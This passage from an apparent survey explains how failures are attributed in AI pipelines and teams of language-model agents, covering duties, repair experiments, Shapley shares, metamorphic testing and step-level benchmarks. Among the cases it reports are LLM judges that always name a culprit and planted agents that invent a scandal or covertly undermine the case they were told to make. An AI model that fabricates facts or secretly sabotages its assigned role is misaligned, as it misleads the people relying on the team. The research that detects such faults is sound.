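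*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines causes with duties. Its system treats a missing action, such as a halt command that nobody sent, as a variable like any other. It reports each participant's degree of responsibility separately from whether that participant broke a duty, and counts a participant as culpable only if it was responsible to some degree and also broke a duty. In case 3, the form reader would be culpable, while the calculator would be involved but not culpable. In case 2, a form reader that followed all its rules and still misread the form would also be involved but not culpable.

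A test with simulated attackers shows why the separation is useful. The attackers arranged for an innocent participant's message to trigger the harm, for example by issuing a harmful command only if that message arrived. In all 600 incidents, the innocent participant was a genuine cause with degree 1, but the system never classified it as culpable.

Du and Chen also ran 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. Their system assigned no blame in any of them, but language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". This is a serious weakness for anyone who plans to ask a language model who was at fault in a case like the first dosing case.

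For a team of language models solving mathematics problems, Du and Chen's system estimated degrees of responsibility with an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language-model judge. However, the correct degrees came from the same kind of definition that the system uses, so the comparison partly measures agreement with that definition. The exact calculation is also slow for large incidents, because each additional candidate doubles the work.

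The verdicts depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of the incidents. In case 1, too, the culprit depends on which module, if any, has a duty to handle units.

Suppliers therefore have good reason to settle the standard before an accident. *Apport des méthodes formelles pour l'exploitation de logs informatiques*, by Astefanoaei, Gössler and colleagues in a French project on software contracts, describes one way to do so. The parties agree in advance who is responsible for each type of malfunction. For example, the hospital and its suppliers could agree that whoever connects two modules is responsible for any mismatch of units between them. This clause would settle case 1 without anyone having to show that a module was broken, provided the parties had thought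 of units when they wrote it.

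## Repairing one module at a time to measure its share

Suppliers can agree in advance who is responsible for a mismatch of units, but the hospital still has to decide which module to improve. To choose, it needs to know how many more doses would be correct if, say, the form reader were better. One way to find out is to simulate the repair by replacing the module's output with a better one, running the rest of the pipeline on it and counting the correct doses.

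### The image-captioning experiment

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) repairs one module at a time in the captioning system that wrongly reported a blender on a cake. The system's visual detector lists words for objects and activities, its language model turns those words into sentences without receiving the photograph, and its reranker picks one of the sentences.

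Building a better version of each module just to test its effect would have taken a lot of engineering. The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to correct the modules' outputs:

1. Workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs. A caption was satisfactory if a majority gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.
2. Workers corrected one module's output. For the detector, they added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, without seeing the photograph. For the reranker, they picked the best of its top ten captions.
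3. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the pipeline and ran the later modules again.
4. Workers rated the new captions.

To repair all three modules, the researchers worked in pipeline order, so that people corrected each later module's response to input that earlier repairs had already improved.

| Module repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
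| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Correcting that assumption cost at most $1,850, the price of the complete set of repairs.

The comparison favours the reranker because it comes last. Workers choosing among ten captions could avoid those spoiled by the detector or the language model, so the reranker's gain includes the benefit of hiding upstream mistakes. But for 19% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so no reranker could have helped. The repairs also use human judgement to simulate a module that the designers might not have been able to build. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by feeding back only some of the corrections.

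### Entangled modules

All three modules contributed to the blender caption, starting with the detector, which gave "blender" a score of only 0.57. Nushi and colleagues call such modules entangled and conclude that nobody can separate their contributions to the mistake.

Repairs would not show which module was at fault either, because deleting "blender" from the word list, deleting the sentence or choosing another caption would each have removed the mistake. The experiment can only measure how often each repair helps.

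Better input can make a caption worse. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption became less accurate, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

Something similar may have affected the totals. Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%. Differences of about one point could be chance in a sample of 1,000, but Nushi and colleagues also found individual examples of how correcting activities could make captions worse. In one, the language model wrote "A woman holding an office" from a corrected list of activities.

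### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later modules on the better input does not always solve the problem. They call an improvement self-defeating when an upstream model gets better at its own task but a downstream model gets worse, even after engineers retrain it on the new output.

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L(w, v) be the average loss (a measure of error) when the downstream model w uses the output of the upstream model v, and let L* be the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best possible downstream model for v's output, and w_H the best one of the type that the engineers chose. Then

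L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)]

| Part, in order | Source of the error | How a better upstream model can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | v's output lacks something the downstream task needs | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, so the next model can't tell breeds apart |
| Approximation error | The chosen type of downstream model is too simple | More accurate points are no longer separable by a straight line, and the next model can only draw straight lines |
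| Estimation error | Training on limited data does not find the best model of that type | More accurate points need a more complicated boundary, and the training examples are too few to learn it |

A fourth problem can arise when two upstream models feed the same downstream model. If one of them improves until its predictions are identical to the other's, the downstream model loses any extra information that its earlier, worse predictions contained.

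Wu and colleagues tested a system like one a self-driving car might use. A depth model compares images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones. Separate models then use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The original depth model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and its average error in the shift was 1.28. A new version, trained to minimise errors in the shift, reduced this to 1.21. The table gives the detectors' average precision in locating objects in three dimensions, where higher is better.

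| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

For cars, the likely explanation is upstream error. The new depth model reduced error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but increased it from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres, and most cars are relatively far away.

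That can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test included only those within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were probably noisier with the new depth model. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new depth model raised Point-RCNN's precision from 30.5 to 34.2. This is good evidence that the training data caused the loss, although 34.2 is no better than the 34.4 it achieved with the original depth model and all the data.

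The hospital could make a similar mistake. A new form reader might misread fewer forms but add a digit more often, which would increase both its accuracy and the number of serious overdoses.

The last column of the table shows that simulated repairs can be misleading. Perfect depth would have helped every detector a great deal, so the results of an experiment like the captioning study would have suggested working on the depth model. But the improvement the researchers actually made lowered the precision of three detectors and hardly changed the fourth.

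### When the most promising module resists repair

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found a similar gap between perfect and practical repairs in a shop's customer-service agent. The agent has four modules, each a call to a language model. A rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner breaks it into steps, a router chooses a tool, and a fourth module writes the reply.

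The researchers replaced each module's output with one from a stronger model and measured the change in a failure score. The score was based on another language model's ratings of how severe each module's mistakes were. Over 500 tasks, replacing the router's output reduced the score most, by 1.02, and replacing the rewriter's reduced it least, by 0.36. They then tried a repair that a developer could use in practice, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to one module's prompt. The table shows the change in the failure score on 111 new tasks. Negative numbers are improvements.

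| Model running the agent | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The difference between the two places was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. The improvement from the rewriter was not significant on its own for any model.

Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the router's usual mistakes, so correcting the router makes them perform worse. Their own results make this doubtful, because giving those modules the right choice every time reduced the failure score by 2.01 with GPT-4o mini. A simpler explanation is that the five examples made the router's choices worse. Either way, the router was the most valuable module to repair, but the developers had no repair that worked. Rewriting its instructions or giving it a stronger model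 had almost no effect.

### Repairs that seem to do nothing

Repairing a module can have no effect even when the module is at fault, because a later module may not be using its output. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a case from a simulated investment agent. One module estimates whether the market is growing, stagnating or in crisis. A generator uses this estimate to produce possible future returns, and an allocator chooses investments.

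The first module was poor at recognising crises, yet giving the generator the true state of the market raised the agent's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15. Even with the true state, the generator's output reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between a growing market and a crisis. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator accurate scenarios, the ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani therefore calls the generator a bottleneck but leaves the verdict on the first module "unresolved". Settling it would require improving the generator and then testing the first module again.

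Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, reports a similar result for a phone app that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A better search model found more relevant passages in the medical guidelines, but the answers did not improve. The small language model that writes the answers gained nothing on average from the passages, so Ren sees more room for improvement in that model and in the collection of guidelines than in search.

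### Averaging over the order of repairs

If modules affect each other in these ways, the gain from one repair depends on which repairs came before it. In a hypothetical pipeline with two faulty modules, A and B, the gain from repairing A would depend on whether B had already been repaired.

| Modules repaired | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| A | 75% |
| B | 58% |
| Both | 90% |

If the developers repair A first, they gain 15 points from A and then 15 from B. If they start with B, they lose 2 points and then gain 32 from A. Anyone who tested each repair only on its own would conclude that B should not be repaired.

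The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages each module's gain over all possible orders:

- A's share = (15 + 32)/2 = 23.5 points
- B's share = (−2 + 15)/2 = 6.5 points

The shares always add up to the total gain, which is 30 points here. With n modules, the share of module i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of modules that does not include i, and v(S) is the success rate after repairing the modules in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the modules in which exactly those in S come before i.

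Repairing B changes the success rate by either −2 or 15 points, depending on whether A is already repaired, and never by B's 6.5-point share. A developer choosing what to do next should therefore use the table of success rates. The shares are more useful for summarising a large table or dividing up a total.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why the effects of corrections need to be averaged when a failure requires two bad steps. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible and their effects add up to 2 instead of 1. Once one step has been corrected, correcting the other has no further effect. The Shapley value averages these two cases and gives each step one half.

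But a share of one half can mean either that one repair is enough or that both are needed. In case 1 of the dosing example, either adding a unit to the form reader's output or making the calculator require one would prevent the overdose, but the patient gets the right dose only if the hospital makes both changes. Each change has a share of one half in both outcomes, so the shares don't distinguish the two situations, although the degree of responsibility does.

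Calculating exact shares also requires testing every combination of repairs, which means eight tests for three modules and 1,024 for ten. Nushi and colleagues reported results for no repair, each single module and all three together, but not for the pairs, so Shapley shares can't be calculated from their results. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, but that doesn't prove that the modules hardly interact, since a helpful interaction between two modules could cancel out a harmful one between a different pair. For longer pipelines, researchers can estimate the shares from a random sample of repair orders, as *Causal Agent Replay* does.

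### Shares measured in real agents

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated shares for the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of AI agents. They started with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, in all four modules and tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with another model.

A larger model did not always help. With Llama 3 70B in all four modules, success at ordering plane tickets fell from 19.9% to 1.6%. The action module's share was −27.5 points, while reasoning contributed +8.9 and the other two almost nothing. On mathematics problems, the action module's share with the same larger model was +32.7 points. A new module can therefore have a negative share without being broken, because it fits badly with that task and the other modules.

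Shares also depend on the starting model, and they changed when the researchers repeated a robot task starting from GPT-3.5. In the reasoning module, 92% of pairs of models ranked in the same order under both starting points, but only 58% did in the reflection module, which is little better than chance.

Averaging also does not remove uncertainty in the measurements. Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of repairs to three parts of the generator's output. Correcting the average returns raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.02, correcting the scenarios raised it by 0.08, and correcting both raised it by 0.22. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, which suggests a strong interaction, but the experiment had only six simulated runs, and the margin of error for the average returns alone was 0.21. Alzahrani concludes that the joint repair helps but that the interaction is unproven.

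### Testing for faults without the right answers

Every experiment so far needed someone or something to supply a better output. *SETA* avoids this by using metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, adding light fog to a photograph of a speed sign should not change the number a module reads from it, and a tester can check this without knowing the number on the sign.

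The method runs the pipeline on an original input and an altered one and compares each module's two outputs. Module i gets a score Sᵢ of 1 if it satisfies all its relations and 0 if it breaks any. A test counts as failed if at least one module scores 0. The failure contribution of module i is

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which module i broke a relation)/(all failed tests)

Dividing by the sum over all modules gives the module's share of the blame:

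αᵢ = FCᵢ/(FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ)

Suppose a detector broke a relation in 80 of 100 failed tests and a classifier did so in 40, with some overlap. Their failure contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are two-thirds and one-third.

The published algorithm also adds a point when a module ran on only one of the two inputs, which can blame the wrong module. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the classifier that reads speed signs doesn't run, so it gets a point for the detector's mistake.

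The main experiment used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects near the track and passes some of them to five specialised classifiers. The researchers altered photographs with noise, blur and simulated weather. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations in the published results. In fog, for instance, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The shares that the formula defines should add up to 1, but these scores don't, so they are safer to use as a ranking.

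In a simpler check, the researchers used the method to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that work side by side. The estimates were only one to two percentage points too high, but the method still misidentified the weakest classifier, choosing one with 80.0% accuracy when another had 79.8%. A third experiment tested a program that reads text in photographs. Averaged over seven examples, its output stayed within two characters of the original for 61% of the alterations. This measures the program's robustness, but the experiment did not test how the method divides blame among modules because it involved only one.

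The researchers warn that the first module seen to fail may not be the source of the failure. Suppose fog slightly shifts the detector's box around a speed sign, but the box still overlaps the original by more than the required 90%, so the detector passes. The shifted box cuts off part of the number, and the classifier reads 80 as 60. The classifier is the first module to break a relation, although the problem started in the detector.

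*SETA* responds to this by counting failures over many tests instead of relying on the order in a single test. That helps if the detector's errors are sometimes large enough to break the detector's relation. If they never are, running more tests only adds evidence against the classifier. The researchers describe the scores as correlational, not causal.

Relations also test only whether a module is consistent, so a module can pass and still be wrong. In case 1, a slightly darker scan would still give 154, and in case 3 it would probably still give the previous patient's 150, so the form reader would pass both times. Other relations would catch these faults. Scanning a different patient's form beforehand should not change the result, and testing this would expose the bug in case 3. A form that says "154 lb" should lead to the same dose as one that says "70 kg", and the pipeline in case 1 fails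 that test. But this relation applies to the whole pipeline, so the hospital could not tell from the failure which module to change.

### What a share means

A module's share in a repair experiment is the expected benefit, over many cases, of repairing that module. It does not identify the cause of a particular harm or prove that the module malfunctioned.

Suppose the hospital processes 10,000 forms. The form reader misreads 80 of them, another 20 give the weight in pounds, and these 100 patients get the wrong dose. A form reader that always returned the number on the form would raise the percentage of correct doses from 99.0% to 99.8%. Forms that accepted only kilograms would raise it to 99.2%. The form reader's share of the errors is therefore 0.8 percentage points, and the forms' share is 0.2.

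The form reader has the larger share, but its 0.8% error rate is within the 1% its specification allows. Its share is also irrelevant to a patient whose form said "154 lb", because the form reader returned that number correctly.

The shares change again if the hospital considers a different repair. A form reader that also converted pounds to kilograms would prevent all 100 wrong doses by itself. New forms would then add 0.2 points if the hospital introduced them first and nothing if it did so afterwards, so the Shapley shares would be 0.9 points for the form reader and 0.1 for the forms. The form reader's share rises even though its past performance is the same.

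## Finding the step that went wrong in teams of language-model agents

An investigator can't work out what went wrong for one patient from shares averaged over 10,000 forms. People who run teams of language-model agents also often need to explain a single failed run. They have its log, which lists every message, tool call and result in order and may be more than a hundred steps long. One agent may have misread a table early on, and the others may have built on the mistake.

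Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the search for the culprit into a task that researchers can score. In this task, called failure attribution, a method reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to the correction. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

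t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0}

Here τ is the recorded run, τₜ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. In case 3 of the dosing example, that agent is the form reader, which returned the previous patient's weight.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer real-world questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, one for each question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. These logs have up to 130 steps.

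Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, they visited the web pages to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Nobody reran the teams with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are the experts' judgements of what a correction would have achieved.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows how often each method was right when GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the question the agents were working on.

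| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Repeated halving | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

When given the whole log, GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time, but on the generated teams it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole log to compare the agents but has trouble finding one detail in a long text. A model that judges one step at a time may instead stop at a mistake that turned out not to matter.

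Combining the two methods, by having the model use the whole log to choose an agent and then go through only that agent's steps, raised exact-step accuracy on Magentic-One from 8% to 12%, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer. Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy on the generated teams from 15% to 26%, but people who investigate a system in use rarely have that answer. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

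The methods were more useful for finding patterns across logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One, even though they were frequently wrong about individual runs. That could be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but not for someone investigating a single failure.

### Replaying a corrected run

The definition of a decisive error suggests a test called counterfactual replay, which involves correcting a step, running the rest again and seeing whether the team now succeeds.

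Researchers can also work in the other direction by planting a fault in a successful run, so that they know where the mistake is without asking an expert. AgenTracer, a model presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, learned to attribute failures from examples its developers made in both ways, according to Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Defa*.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in runs where agents had successfully browsed the web or fixed software. They made an agent ignore an instruction, repeat itself or stop too early, among other faults. They checked every altered run by hand and discarded the unreasonable ones. The resulting dataset, AgentErrata, has 303 runs in which the planted fault made the task fail.

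Replay gives better evidence than an opinion about what would have happened, but it isn't always possible. A web page may have changed since the original run, or an agent may already have sent a payment.

Chance can also mislead an investigator, because language models often give different outputs when rerun. Suppose the decisive error is at step 11, and 10% of reruns succeed by luck even if the correction is irrelevant. If the investigator tests a correction to each of the ten earlier steps with one rerun, the chance that at least one irrelevant correction will seem to rescue the run is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The investigator will then blame the wrong step, since the earliest decisive error counts. To avoid this, the investigator would have to rerun the team many times from each step, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

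### Following an error through the log

Most recent methods trace the failure without rerunning anything. They ask a language model to work out which earlier steps each step used, and then follow these connections.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a Who&When log in which a team had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

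Their method, DeFA, connects the steps as 12 → 16 → 19 and compares what each step received with what it did. The table at step 12 was right and step 19 only repeated the count, so DeFA blames step 16, as the human experts did. In general, it works as follows:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose results or instructions it used. It divides long logs into segments and reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
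2. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected the result.
4. It asks a language model which of these steps was decisive, including whether the agent could have done something better at that point.

DeFA found the exact step that went wrong in 52.7% of the 184 logs. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the explanations of how errors had spread between them, accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the explanations help the model choose between suspicious steps as well as find them.

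Even a perfect final judgement would have found the labelled step in only 83% of logs, because the list of candidates didn't include it in the rest. DeFA also still did poorly on long logs, finding the exact step in only 17% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

A team of agents can fail because an error spreads from one step to the next, or because the team keeps repeating an action that gets it nowhere. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that searches for both patterns. EMFA works backwards to possible sources from the wrong answer, or from the last step if the team never answered. It searches separately for the step that started or sustained a loop. Each search supplies at most two candidates.

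Removing the search for loops lowered EMFA's exact-step accuracy from 50% to 33% on the generated teams, but only from 33% to 31% on Magentic-One, a difference of about one log.

In EMFA's last stage, which Liao and colleagues call "counterfactual verification", a language model judges whether a small repair to each candidate would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the team. This avoids the computation and randomness of a rerun, but a model that misinterprets the task can also misjudge the repair.

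### Separating introduced errors from inherited ones

A connection between two steps shows where information came from, but not whether the receiving agent used it correctly. *BLADE* presents a method that checks this directly.

In one example, a team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported them as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team gave that as its answer. The agent's report and the final answer were both wrong, and both depended on earlier steps, but the error began in the agent's report.

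To tell such steps apart, the method uses Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text:

1. For each step, Jev chooses the earlier step that it mainly depends on. It also looks for any earlier step that it repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. For each step, the method selects at most two earlier steps that it probably relied on. Each such pair is a handoff.
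3. Jev classifies how the receiving step used the information. It may have used it faithfully, misread it, treated a guess as a fact, or used something that did not fit the task, such as a figure in the wrong unit. It may also have passed on an existing error or repaired one.
4. Jev reads the whole log again, with these findings as hints, and chooses the decisive step. It can still choose a step that has no finding against it.

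In the birthplace example, the agent's use of the program's output should count as a misreading and the final answer as passing on an existing error. The last stage matters because a misreading may not affect the result, or another agent may correct it later.

The audits improved the results only slightly. Jev found the exact step in 24.1% of the Magentic-One logs without the audits and 31.0% with them, a gain of about four logs. For the generated teams, the figures were 50.0% and 54.0%, a gain of about five logs. On Magentic-One, the simple method of repeatedly halving the log also reached 31.0% when it used Jev.

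The method can check only what the log contains. In case 3, it could detect that the calculator inherited the wrong weight only if the log included the form, or at least its text.

### Asking the agents themselves

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents investigate their own failures. Each agent reviewed what it had done and what it had seen others do, then voted privately on which parts of the system were at fault. The researchers compared the combined votes with the verdict of a single language model that read the whole session.

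One of their tests used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. In each session, the researchers made one agent misbehave, for example by having the news analyst invent a corporate scandal. A data feed in the sessions also reported financial results from after the simulated date, which was odd but harmless.

When the agents ran on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and voted without seeing one another's reports, they found the planted fault in 85% of sessions, compared with 54% for the single model. When they read everyone's reports before voting, their accuracy fell to 36%. Many reports had mentioned the odd financial results, so agents also suspected the fundamentals analyst, which had used those results. They often still named the true culprit, but the innocent analyst received at least as many votes. Letting the agents question one another raised accuracy only to 67%.

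The researchers also planted faults in a simulated clinic for children with cerebral palsy. In one scenario, a doctor agent misreported how much pain a patient was in. In another, a parent pressed the staff for too many therapy sessions. The DeepSeek agents identified the parent as the cause in none of ten trials when they voted directly from the log, but in all ten when each agent wrote a report first.

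Some faults remained very hard to find. In the trading firm, one agent was supposed to argue for an investment but undermined the case while appearing to make it. The agents identified it in only 3 of 51 sessions in the version with shared reports and questioning.

The comparison may favour the votes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used the true number of faults to decide how many of the top-scoring candidates to name, while the single model's answer had to match the planted faults exactly. A single model that named the faulty agent but also a non-faulty one would therefore score zero.

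Their results for 121 of the logs from the generated teams show a sign of this. The votes named the right agent in 55% of these logs, and the single model did so in 31%. The teams had two to four agents, so a random pick would have been right about 36% of the time. The researchers did not ask the agents to find the step, so these figures can't be compared with exact-step accuracy. In the clinic and the trading firm, the votes also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single verdict.

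### How the scores compare

The table shows exact-step accuracy on Who&When when methods are not given the correct answers. For most methods, the combined figures are weighted averages of the two groups' figures. The AgenTracer figures come from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Model | Magentic-One | Generated teams | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| One step at a time, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 9% | 15% | 13% |
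| AgenTracer | Its own trained model | 21% | 37% | 32% |
| AgentScope, Bi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 22% | 29% | 27% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| *BLADE* | Jev | 31% | 54% | 47% |
| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 53% |

The methods in the last three rows, all from 2026, find the exact step about half the time and the right agent in 64% to 72% of logs. This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but the order of the last three rows is weak evidence of which method is best, because each uses a different language model.

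The model can matter more than the method. Reading the whole log at once found the exact step in about 10% of the logs when Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, 18% when Deng and colleagues used GLM-5.2, and 42% when the *BLADE* researchers used Jev. Jev's audits added only five percentage points. Newer models aren't always better. EMFA scored 50% on the generated teams with GPT-4o but only about 40% with three other models its developers tried, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

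Exact-step accuracy also exaggerates some differences between methods. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 17.9% of logs but came within one step in 46.7%. For DeFA, the figures were 52.7% and 57.1%. Accepting near misses therefore shrinks the gap from 35 percentage points to 10. Some near misses may be errors in counting the steps. That might help explain Jev's high score, because Jev chooses from a list of numbered steps instead of writing the number itself.

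Whether a near miss matters depends on why someone is looking for the faulty step. A near miss that narrows a developer's search from 130 steps to three saves a lot of work. But neighbouring steps often belong to different agents, so an investigator who is one step off may blame the wrong supplier.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The same methods score much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the faults. Because the benchmark includes runs of Magentic-One, *BLADE* could compare natural and planted failures in the same system. Its method found the exact step in 31% of the natural failures and 81% of the planted ones.

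Length explains part of this gap, since the natural logs are often much longer. Accuracy was 56% on planted failures in which the agents took more than seven steps. Planted faults also seem to stand out more. When the audit flagged a step as introducing an error, that step was the decisive one 60% of the time in planted failures, but only 12% of the time in the Who&When logs, where the failures were natural. Agents in a natural failure may make many small mistakes that look just as suspicious as the decisive one.

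Planted faults can also leave clues that a real investigator would never have. Who&When Pro's files revealed the altered step in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, because the orchestrator's record of its own instructions differed from the log only at that step. The researchers removed this record before testing any method.

AgentErrata shows that planted faults can be hard to locate. With GPT-4o, AgentScope found the exact faulty step in 30% of AgentErrata's runs, about the same as on the generated teams in Who&When. Reading the whole log at once found it in only 2%. The difficulty evidently depends heavily on how researchers plant the faults, so a high score on planted faults is weak evidence that a method will find natural ones.

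### Which mistake should count?

These scores also depend on whether the experts labelled the right step. They marked 17% to 26% of their own labels as uncertain, depending on the expert and the type of system. When they voted on one another's uncertain labels, they disagreed with 9% to 50% of those labels before reaching a consensus. Taking these ranges at face value, the experts openly disagreed about roughly 2% to 13% of the logs, far too few to explain why the best methods miss about half of the steps.

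More seriously, the definition can mean two things. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 3 and fixes it at step 4, and another agent misreads a table at step 20. Zhang and colleagues say that after a correction, the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the later agents make no more mistakes, correcting the spelling at step 3 leads to success, and step 3 is the decisive error. If the later agents instead behave as they really would after the correction, one of them still misreads the table, and step 20 is the decisive error.

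On the first reading, the decisive error is nearly always the first mistake in the log, even if it did no harm. The second reading is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but nobody can confirm the answer without rerunning the team. The experts do not seem to have followed either reading strictly, because when several agents had made mistakes, they had to pick out the most severe ones.

In one log that Bi and colleagues examined, the web-browsing agent in Magentic-One had to collect information about television series. At step 4 it returned a page of search results without extracting any details. The experts labelled this as the decisive error, but Bi and colleagues consider it a reasonable first step in a search. Later, at steps 11 and 15 for example, the agent kept clicking on the same page and found no new information, even after the orchestrator gave it more precise instructions.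 The run ended because a content filter blocked one of the orchestrator's requests.

We could reasonably blame step 4, the loop or the filter. A better search at step 4 might have avoided the loop. Breaking the loop later might still have saved the run, and removing the filter would at least have given the team more time to recover. Bi and colleagues designed AgentScope to choose the error that best explains the failure, so it can lose points for a sensible answer that isn't the earliest error. They report that this happened often when it used GPT-5.1.

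Choosing the earliest decisive error can also put the blame on an agent for a mistake it was expected to make occasionally. Suppose the hospital in case 2 adds a proofreader to the pipeline, an agent that is supposed to compare every reading with the form. The form reader returns 170 instead of 70, and the proofreader approves it without looking at the form. Correcting either agent would have prevented the overdose, so the rule selects the form reader, which erred first. But the form reader's specification allows a 1% rate of such errors, and the hospital added the proofreader to catch them, so the proofreader is the agent that failed to do its job.

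An investigator could avoid this by separating what caused the failure from what each agent was supposed to do, as Du and Chen do. That requires a record of each agent's duties, which Who&When only partly provides. For the generated teams, it includes the agents' instructions, but these don't specify how often an agent may be wrong.

### When every agent followed its instructions

In case 1, where the form gave the weight in pounds, every module met its contract. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error requires a mistake by an agent, so strictly speaking this run has no decisive error.

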